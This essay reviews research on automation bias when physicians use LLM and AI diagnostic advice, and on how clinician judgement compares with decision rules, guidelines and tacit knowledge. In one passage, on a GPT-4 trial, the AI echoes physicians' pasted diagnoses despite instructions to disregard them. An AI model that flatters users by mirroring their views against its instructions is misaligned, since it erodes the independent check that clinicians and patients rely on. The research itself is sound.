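LLMs might make the problem worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

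Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half the vignettes contained an error, so these averages understate the effect of the errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes without errors, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the three with errors. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so choosing to consult it did not protect them.

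The trial had no group working without AI, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Some physicians in the first group probably got a diagnosis from ChatGPT that they would have missed alone. The 14-point difference therefore includes both correct answers that physicians abandoned because of bad advice and help that the other group never received. Dratsch's comparison between right and wrong suggestions has the same weakness. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how each clinician would have answered without advice.

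### Errors that the AI made itself

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After answering, they saw the answer of CORA, a system in which an LLM searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody planted errors, but CORA was wrong on some questions, which the invitation to the study did not mention.

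After seeing CORA's advice, physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. By Schemmer's measures, they switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

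The citations strongly affected both figures:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: stood firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues explain that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that settles the question. A reader who checks the source may still feel reassured by it.

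Yet the same table makes the physicians' behaviour look fairly sensible. Among disagreements in which one side was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so switching was usually the right choice. Across all 219 disagreements in which one side was right, with or without supporting citations, physicians ended up right in 141, but would have been right in 171 if they had always adopted CORA's answer. On average they trusted CORA too little, even though they trusted some of its wrong answers too much. The effect of the citations themselves remains uncertain, because the figures for physicians keeping their own answer come from only 48 decisions and the citation ratings were physicians' opinions, not something the researchers varied.

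Rosbach and colleagues studied how pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, and if a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that cut-off, the test may miss a mutation and mislead the choice of treatment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage in 20 images by eye, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

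With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But following the AI moved their estimates from the right side of the 25% cut-off to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the right side in only 29. Advice can reduce the average error while putting more estimates on the wrong side of a cut-off, because an estimate can become more accurate without crossing it.

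The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. An expert who would have said 20% but saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 30%, on the other side of the cut-off, without deciding to follow the AI. A ten-second countdown did not make wrong changes more common, but the resulting estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

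The 7% could be too high as a measure of automation bias because estimates by eye vary. Some experts whose first estimate was near 25% would have given one on the other side of it two weeks later even without advice, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to find out how many. The 7% could also be too low, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

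The gains and losses in the studies that recorded an unaided answer differ widely:

| Study | Answers | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 |

Automation bias cannot explain all the losses, because in 33 of the 46 ear cases the clinician first agreed with the AI on the right diagnosis and then changed to a wrong one. The balance between gains and losses depends mostly on how much more often the AI is right than the clinician, which is why the pathologists gained least.

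### Physicians who could see that the AI was wrong

Doctors in practice also learn how their patients fare, and this feedback might expose a bad system over time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up illness. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

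In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about five more patients in every 30 would stay ill because of a false label.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. The label accounts for the gap of about 20 points. The rest of the rating looks like a different error, which people make even without AI, of crediting a drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

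Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians did not know the disease, had no other information about the patients and had no reason to think the AI was experimental. Learning was also difficult, because a physician who followed the labels in the second experiment left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison. This excuse is weaker for patients with the other label, because physicians left most of them untreated and could see that they recovered just as often.

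### What vignettes can and cannot show

Researchers use vignettes because they know the right answer to each case and can randomly assign who gets bad advice. If the group given bad advice does worse, the advice is the likely cause. Medical records seldom allow this inference, since they don't show what a doctor would have decided without the advice.

A vignette trial cannot show how often automation bias harms patients. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right without it, and how often the clinician follows its wrong advice. Researchers raise the system's error rate far above normal when they plant errors in half the cases, as in the Pakistan trial. With a more accurate system, harm can be rare even if clinicians are easily swayed. In a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis from lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive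 Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's opinion in 0.6% of observations, and they clearly adopted an AI error in only 0.2%.

The share of clinicians who follow incorrect advice also varies widely. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mainly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite trusting them less on average than the correct ones. The same article contrasts this with a study in which 223 dermatologists judging images mostly kept to their own opinion and relied little on the AI.

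It is unclear whether clinicians would do better or worse outside the experiment. A vignette lists the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat the examination or notice that the patient looks too well for the diagnosis. That should make errors easier to catch. But real errors are rare and occur in the middle of other work. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to notice a system's mistakes when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift.

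### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer, and there is some evidence for it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. Physicians did so too, most of all when the recommendation came with an explanation from an LLM. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which the same precaution helped trainee teachers resist bad advice about teaching.

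In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six vignettes and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other saw it after answering with the usual resources. Overall scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only the usual resources averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

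This does not settle whether deciding first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors in it. The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it would usually have raised their scores. A precaution against over-reliance can look useless or even harmful when the advice tested is nearly always good. Still, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, though they rose in 52.

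The physicians also influenced the AI in the trial. Those who went first pasted their answers into it along with the case, and it tended to agree with them even though it was instructed to disregard their input. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This makes the AI's opinion much less useful as a check. Designers could avoid the problem by having the AI answer from the patient's record alone and hiding its answer until the physician has decided.

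Deciding before seeing the advice is not enough to prevent automation bias when bad advice looks well supported. CORA's users all answered before seeing its advice, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted.

### Warnings, explanations and accountability

Clinicians who knew which answers to doubt would not have to distrust all of them equally. The group behind the trial in Pakistan tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the six. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of its advice on each case, shown with a traffic light and based on the average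 verdict of three LLMs from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

We can't tell from the trial which cue helped, but judging from another study, the traffic light probably helped more than the test score. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Its summary does not describe the participants as clinicians. Telling them the AI's record on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while telling them its overall accuracy did not.

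Three LLMs may also detect planted errors more easily than real ones. A planted error changes an answer that the LLM got right, so other LLMs are likely to disagree with it. When an LLM makes its own mistake on a difficult case, others trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

The wording of a general warning may also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which volunteers sorted images of dark and light cells. Those who had read that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of the samples that it tended to get wrong, compared with 20% for those who had read the equivalent statement that it was "80% correct" and 29% for those given no information.

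Explanations have a poor record of protecting clinicians from wrong advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that giving reasons can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. This fits the experience with CORA's citations. An explanation helps only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and an LLM can usually produce a plausible reason for right or wrong advice.

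According to *Check the box!*, older work in flight simulators found that holding people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, as did telling them about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system. Adding a second crew member did not help. If the same is true in hospitals, asking a colleague to look at the same screen may be a weak check, though the medical trials above don't seem to have tested this. Training has limits too, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it.

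### Why the same clinicians ignore alerts and follow advice

Clinicians are known for overriding alerts, but they also abandon correct answers when a computer gives different advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both patterns, with clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations in some studies and dismissing alerts in others. Three differences between alerts and advice explain much of this.

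The biggest difference between CORA and the earlier example of a hospital alert for a rare condition is how often each is right. In that example, 86% of alerts were false, so a clinician who doubted one was usually correct, whereas a physician who disagreed with CORA was usually mistaken. Clinicians who go with whichever has usually been right, their own judgement or the system's output, will therefore dismiss the alerts and follow CORA. This works for most patients, but it fails those whose alert is true or whose advice from CORA is wrong.

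A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, so accepting it means undoing that choice. Advice on a diagnosis often comes while the doctor is still undecided, so accepting it finishes the task. Dismissing the alert and accepting the advice both save effort, so tiredness can make doctors more likely to do either. The emergency doctors who stopped opening the SHAKED tool late in their shifts avoided extra work, as does a tired doctor who leaves an automatic reading unchecked.

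Finally, some advice takes much more work to check than other advice. A doctor can often settle an allergy alert by asking the patient one question. To check a suggested diagnosis, the doctor may have to work through the case again, and to check an estimate of tumour cells, a pathologist would have to count them. Clinicians who check may still use a poor test, such as whether a citation is about the right disease.

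A single system can cause both errors on the same ward. Nurses may dismiss most sepsis alerts because they are false, yet take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine. In the earlier research on admitted patients, the Epic model missed two thirds of those with sepsis, so the absence of an alert would be weak evidence that a patient does not have it.

Making alerts more accurate should reduce alert fatigue but could make clinicians less watchful. Suppose one system is wrong for 20 patients in 100 and clinicians catch 65% of its errors, which leaves seven. Suppose a better system is wrong for only two, but clinicians trust it more and catch only 20% of its errors, which leaves between one and two. The better system is safer overall, but its remaining errors are likely to affect patients who are exceptions to the rules, whom the clinician's judgement was supposed to protect.

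## Rules against clinicians: which is more accurate, and for whom

Hospitals let clinicians overrule software on the assumption that they will do so for the patients whom the rule gets wrong. Such exceptions exist, but the assumption also requires clinicians to recognise them and to follow the rule when it is right. A doctor who recognises every exception can still easily do worse than the rule alone by also overruling it for many patients it gets right.

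### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician reviews the answers and reverses 100 of them. If 30 of those 100 were wrong, the clinician corrects 30 errors and creates 70 new ones, so the number of correct answers falls to 800 + 30 − 70 = 760. If 70 were wrong, it rises to 840. Overriding the rule therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong.

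Reversing a rule's verdicts improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are correct, which is hard when the rule is wrong for only one patient in five. Among 1,000 patients, such a rule is right for 800. A clinician who reversed 100 of its verdicts at random would correct about 20 errors and introduce about 80, leaving about 740 right. A clinician who corrected 30 errors in 100 reversals would be better than chance at finding them, but would still leave only 760 right, 40 fewer than the rule alone.

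When a question has two possible answers, a clinician who overrides a rule improves its accuracy only if more than half of the verdicts they reverse are wrong. This becomes harder as the rule improves. Suppose a clinician notices 40% of a rule's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct verdicts. If the rule is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, the clinician corrects 80 errors and creates 40, so the number of correct verdicts rises to 840. If the rule is right for 950, the same clinician corrects 20 errors and creates about 48, so the number falls to about 922. When there are more than two possible answers, the clinician may also replace one wrong answer with another, so an even larger share of the reversed verdicts may have to be wrong.

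Clinicians can be right to override most alerts but usually wrong to override one kind. When reviewers checked overrides of drug alerts at a teaching hospital, they judged more than half appropriate, but found that clinicians were nearly always wrong to dismiss suggestions based on kidney function.

The result changes when a missed disease is worse than a needless treatment. Go back to the drug with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, and suppose that all 100 overrides go in the same direction:

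| 100 overrides | Change in correct verdicts | Change in benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|
| From "don't treat" to "treat", 30 of them right | −40 | 30 × 9 − 70 × 1 = +200 |
| From "treat" to "don't treat", 70 of them right | +40 | 70 × 1 − 30 × 9 = −200 |

The first clinician, who overrides the rule in order to treat, makes decisions less accurate but leaves patients better off. The second, who overrides it in order to withhold treatment, makes decisions more accurate but leaves patients worse off. Because the drug's treatment threshold is 10%, an override towards treatment benefits patients on balance if it is right more than 10% of the time, while an override away from treatment has to be right more than 90% of the time. A doctor who often treats patients the rule would leave untreated may therefore look like a poor judge in a study that counts errors and still be doing the right thing.

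### Prediction by formula

The best-known evidence against expert judgement comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared predictions by trained people who judged each case with predictions from a formula or a table of past results. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a student would get good grades, a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover from a psychosis. The clinicians did better in at most one. Meehl treated patients himself as a psychotherapist and was not hostile to clinicians.

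In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, many of them from medicine. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. The formulas' advantage held regardless of the clinicians' profession or experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the person.

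On the count least favourable to clinicians, they were more accurate than the formula in only eight of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl found nothing that these eight had in common, though they had hoped to identify a field in which judgement excels. They attributed the eight results to chance and to clinicians having had more information than the formula.

A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a clinician who sees a case twice may answer differently. It also gives each fact the weight that past outcomes justify. Consistency alone can make a formula built to imitate an expert more accurate than that expert.

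These results are better evidence for formulas than for guidelines, because a committee may choose a guideline's conditions and cut-offs partly by judgement, as with the 6.5% HbA1c cut-off for diabetes. Such a guideline is as consistent as a formula but may weight the factors differently. Most of the studies also compared a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, so they did not test what happens when clinicians override a formula. A clinician who makes worse predictions than a formula could still catch a few of its errors.

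### Emergency doctors against checklists

Emergency doctors must decide quickly whether to scan, admit or discharge a patient, and researchers have produced many checklists and scores to help. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed 2,060 research articles published in Annals of Emergency Medicine between 1998 and 2015. Of these, 171 measured how well an aid performed, whether it was a single blood test or a formal scoring system. Forty of the 171 relied on existing databases and so could not include a doctor's opinion. Only 15 of the other 131 compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgement. Schriger and colleagues found six more comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid did better than the doctors in two of the 21.

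The aid won in only two of 21 studies, where Grove's figures would lead us to expect seven to ten. The two results are not quite opposites, though, because Grove's analysis has a separate category for draws, while this one records a study in which the aid and the doctors did about equally well only as not a win for the aid. Small studies also often fail to detect a modest difference.

The lack of comparisons between rules and clinicians makes a rule's accuracy hard to interpret. The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern argues in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023) that researchers should test a decision rule as they would any new diagnostic test, by comparing it with what doctors use now, their own judgement. Otherwise a rule that finds 95% of cases looks impressive even if doctors were already finding 99%.

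Most children who hit their heads are fine, and a few have bleeding in the brain. A CT scan finds the bleeding but exposes the child to radiation. Three rules, PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE, use symptoms and the details of the accident to identify children at risk. *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules* (Babl, Oakley and colleagues, 2018) compares all three with what doctors did for 18,913 children with mild head injuries at ten hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. Of these children, 160 had an important brain injury.

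| | Injuries found, of 160 |
|---|---|
| PECARN | 159 |
| Doctors' decisions to scan | 158 |
| CHALICE | 148 |
| CATCH | 147 |

The doctors found nearly all the injuries while scanning only 8.3% of the children, including 1,421 who had no important injury. Babl and colleagues conclude that the rules could do little to improve detection in these hospitals and might lead to more scans.

The doctors' measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because a child who wasn't scanned would count as injured only if the injury came to light later. But few important injuries are likely to have gone undetected, since the term usually means an injury that leads to surgery, a breathing tube, several nights in hospital or death.

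An earlier and smaller study, *Comparison of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE rules for children* (2014), had a different result. Of its 1,009 children, 21 had important injuries, and both PECARN and the doctors found all of them. But the doctors scanned about half of the other children, while PECARN flagged 38%, or roughly 120 fewer. The rule could have helped these doctors, who scanned a much larger share of children than the Australian doctors did, but not the Australian ones. If PECARN also flagged 38% of the children without important injuries in Australia and New Zealand, that would be about 7,100 children, five times as many as the doctors there scanned. Doctors could observe some of the flagged children for a few hours instead of scanning them.

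In the same study, the doctors estimated each child's risk. If they had scanned only the children to whom they gave a risk of 1% or more, they would have missed one of the 21 injuries and scanned about 180 fewer uninjured children. So they were more cautious than their own estimates suggested. Whether that was sensible depends on how many needless scans are acceptable to avoid missing one brain injury, which can't be determined from measures of accuracy.

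Doctors also do well with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, using gestalt, their overall impression without a score. The review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* reports that experienced clinicians' gestalt was about as accurate as scoring systems in a few studies, but there is more doubt about inexperienced clinicians. A 2013 editorial, *When do clinical decision rules improve patient care?*, suggests that skilled clinicians should probably abandon two common scores for the condition, because one study found them inferior to gestalt. That advice doesn't apply to new doctors, for whom the scores may well be better.

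### When doctors depart from a guideline

Economists have studied this question using records of ordinary practice, comparing doctors' treatment decisions with what a guideline or model would have recommended and examining how patients fared when the two differed. The most thorough of these studies concerns atrial fibrillation, and the researchers changed their minds about it.

Anticoagulants cut the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation by about two thirds, but they more than double the risk of major bleeding. American guidelines adopted the CHADS2 score in 2006 to decide who should take them. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. The guidelines generally favour anticoagulants for patients with two or more points. The score predicts strokes but gives no way to weigh the risk of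 bleeding.

*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) studied nearly 5,800 physicians who treated 113,000 new patients in the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel. The researchers searched each physician's notes for the first mention of CHADS2, to see how prescribing changed once the physician knew about the score. Prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with high scores. Even then, physicians departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so ignorance of it was not the main reason for departures.

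The team then examined whether the departures were good for patients. Using data from eight randomised trials, they trained a model to estimate how much the anticoagulant warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. The estimated reduction was about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and 3 for those near the bottom. By this measure, the physicians' choices of whom to treat were about as good as random selection. Treating the same number of patients, but choosing those with the highest CHADS2 scores, would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. Choosing those with the highest estimated benefit would have prevented 22% more.

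According to Abaluck and colleagues, this conclusion assumes that the trial results held for the veterans and that physicians were not acting on relevant facts missing from the trial data. They tested the second assumption by adding factors that doctors often mention, such as a patient's risk of falling, and found that these explained very little of the physicians' choices. But the case against the physicians turned out to depend on whether warfarin makes some patients bleed more than others, which the trials were too small to show.

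Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in a later version of the paper retitled *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, compared two possibilities. The extra bleeding from the drug may be unrelated to how much a patient benefits, or it may be proportional to the patient's risk of bleeding without the drug. The choice matters because the patients who stand to gain most are also, on the whole, the most likely to bleed. Old age and high blood pressure raise the risk of both stroke and bleeding.

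In a hypothetical example, warfarin would lower one patient's risk of stroke by 6 percentage points and another's by 3. Their risks of bleeding without it are 8% and 2%. If the drug adds 2.5 points of bleeding risk to each, it prevents 2.4 strokes per extra bleed in patients like the first and 1.2 in patients like the second, so the first has the stronger case for treatment. If it instead raises each patient's bleeding risk by half, it adds 4 points and 1 point. It then prevents 1.5 and 3 strokes per extra bleed, so the second patient has the stronger case.

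Under the proportional assumption, more than 90% of physicians did better than the CHADS2 score, and following the score strictly could be worse than treating patients at random. Under the other assumption, no physician did better than the score. The trial data are too imprecise to show which assumption is right, because the estimated link between underlying bleeding risk and extra bleeding across the trials was 0.3 with a standard error of 0.42, which is compatible with either no link or a strong one.

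So the same choices by the same doctors can look like carelessness or good judgement, depending on a fact about warfarin that nobody has measured well. The physicians generally considered bleeding risk, which the score does not include. They also differed widely from one another, and their combined opinion was probably better than most individual ones. Chan, in a summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, reports that ranking patients by how likely physicians in general were to treat them gave better results than strictly following the known guidelines.

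Doctors do worse in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a study of testing for heart attacks. The data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of the patients to predict what a stress test or an angiogram would show, using only what was in the record when the doctor had to decide. They used the model to find groups of patients in the remaining third whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what had happened to those patients instead of assuming that the model was right.

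Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Together, the tests cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which many health economists would accept, but 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Over the next 30 days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines call for testing, and a third of those events were deaths. Many of these patients had not had an ECG, which suggests that their doctors had not suspected a heart problem, rather than suspecting one and deciding against an invasive test.

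The strongest evidence comes from chance differences in staffing. Some shifts tested more than others, and a patient's time of arrival decided which staff they saw. On average, more testing had no detectable effect on patients. But among patients the model rated as high risk, those who arrived on the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points (32%) less likely to die in the following year. This result is hard to explain if the doctors on the other shifts had good private reasons for not testing.

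Mullainathan and Obermeyer think doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to the typical symptom, chest pain. Telling doctors to test more or less would not fix this, because it would not change how they rank patients. The shifts that tested least did fewer needless tests, but they also tested fewer of the patients who needed it.

The value of discretion can also depend on the doctor. In *Understanding Doctor Decision Making*, Currie and MacLeod (2020) used insurance claims to study how doctors choose among antidepressants, which work differently in different people. Patients of skilled doctors did better when the doctor prescribed a wider range of drugs, unless the doctor broke even the loose guidelines that professional bodies set for depression.

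A doctor's skill should matter so much because tailoring treatment helps only if the doctor can tell which patients need something different. Suppose the usual antidepressant helps half of all patients, and another helps 80% of a particular fifth of them but only 20% of everyone else. A doctor who always prescribes the usual drug helps 50 patients in 100. One who can identify the special fifth and gives them the other drug helps 56. One who can't identify them and gives the other drug to 20 patients at random helps about 46. This third doctor would do better to follow the rule, but prescribes each drug as often as the second, so prescribing rates alone can't distinguish them.

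Doctors who depart from guidelines seem to believe in what they are doing. Abaluck and colleagues cite a study by Finkelstein and colleagues which suggests that experts depart from guidelines even when they or a close relative are the patient. This makes laziness or payment for tests a less convincing explanation, but the doctors could still be wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

Which is more accurate depends partly on what information each has. If a researcher gives a psychologist and a formula the same file, the psychologist's only contribution is a different way of combining the facts, and formulas do that well. An emergency doctor, by contrast, can see things that are not in the file, such as whether a child is drowsy or running around the waiting room. The main model in the heart-attack study did not include ECG traces, but the researchers had them for some patients. When they added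 the traces, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients and for all of the highest-risk ones whom doctors had not tested. The doctors had seen the traces, so some of their apparent mistakes were not mistakes. Extra information doesn't always help, though, as the results with interviews show.

The studies also differ in the rules and the doctors they compare. Grove's formulas came from data, CHADS2 adds up points for five risk factors but predicts the wrong thing for the decision at hand, and PECARN is designed to miss almost no serious brain injuries. The doctors in Australia and New Zealand were already so accurate that a rule could add little, and in studies of lung clots, judgement seems to do best when the doctors are experienced.

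Sometimes rules and clinicians differ only in the thresholds they use. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between them mostly to this. A doctor who scans more children will find more injuries and raise more false alarms than a rule with a higher threshold, without being any better at telling injured children from uninjured ones.

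Some rules include the clinician's opinion, so comparing them with clinicians doesn't fully separate rule from judgement. In the Wells score for lung clots, the doctor's suspicion is one of the most heavily weighted items. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of surgeons' predictions, describes a risk score called SORT that became significantly more accurate when its makers added the clinician's assessment. But the gains from such combinations were generally small, and in one study the researchers tuned the combined score on the same patients they used to test it, which biased the comparison in its favour.

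Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. The head injury studies use injuries found, the atrial fibrillation study uses strokes prevented per bleed, and the reviews of drug alerts use another clinician's opinion that an override was appropriate. Researchers seldom test guidelines against any such measure. The economist Charles Manski, in VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*, points out that many people believe patients do better when clinicians follow guidelines, but that no analysis of patients' welfare supports this belief. The 2022 results on atrial fibrillation seemed to provide such an analysis, but the team later revised them.

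Very few studies measure how often the rule was wrong in the cases where someone overrode it, which is what the break-even condition requires. The clearest example is from outside medicine. Abaluck and colleagues cite work by Hoffman and colleagues on managers who could overrule a computer's hiring recommendations. The managers often did so, and the results were worse.

Hospitals could try the same with their own overrides, since their software already stores the advice and the clinician's response. But if a doctor treats a patient against a rule's advice and the patient recovers, nobody can see what would have happened without the treatment. One solution is to compare similar patients, as the heart-attack study did, according to whether they happened to arrive when the doctors on duty often overrode the rule or rarely did.

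## Tacit knowledge: what clinicians know and cannot fully state

Emergency doctors can describe some of what they notice about a patient, but sometimes they can say only that a child did not look right.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. If clinicians rely on such knowledge, programmers may be unable to put it into a rule. How serious this problem is depends on why the knowledge is unstated, and the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three possible reasons.

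### Unwritten, bodily and social knowledge

Some knowledge is unstated only because nobody has written it down. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular babies and found a range of signs, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. New nurses now learn these signs on a course. A clinician's failure to explain a judgement when first asked is therefore weak evidence that nobody could explain it.

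Clinicians also rely on trained perception and physical skill. *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* (Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with COVID-19 whose blood oxygen readings were sometimes in the low 80s and occasionally in the 70s, although he was receiving oxygen. A healthy reading is about 95% or more. Researchers have variously proposed ventilating patients when the reading falls below 92%, 90%, 88% or 85%, so a doctor who heard only the man's readings by telephone would have good reason to order a ventilator. At the bedside, he was breathing fast but reported no distress, and his mind was clear. Laghi and colleagues would consider a ventilator for such a patient if he became confused, a sign that the brain may be short of oxygen. The man later went home and completed twelve weeks of rehabilitation.

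A nurse could report some of this by telephone, for instance that the patient is alert and speaking in full sentences. But somebody still has to judge whether he is struggling to breathe, and a written description does not teach a beginner to judge this as well as someone who has watched hundreds of breathless patients. Laghi and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can replace a skilled physician at the bedside, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that each oxygen measurement is misleading when used alone. This is partly because the fingertip device can be wrong by four points or more and partly because the reading leaves out how much blood the heart is pumping. A rule that combined several measurements with the patient's mental state might do much better.

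The third reason is that some knowledge depends on belonging to a community. Greenhalgh and Wieringa (2011), in *Is it time to drop the ‘knowledge translation’ metaphor?*, give the example of a prompt that appears on a GP's screen during a consultation with anyone aged 15 to 25, recommending that the GP offer chlamydia screening. This is easy to raise with a patient who has come about contraception, but raising it with one whose father has just died could damage the patient's trust in the doctor. Nobody could list every such situation, and what counts as tactful varies between communities and changes over time. Collins regards this as the hardest kind of knowledge for a machine to acquire, because people learn it by taking part in a society.

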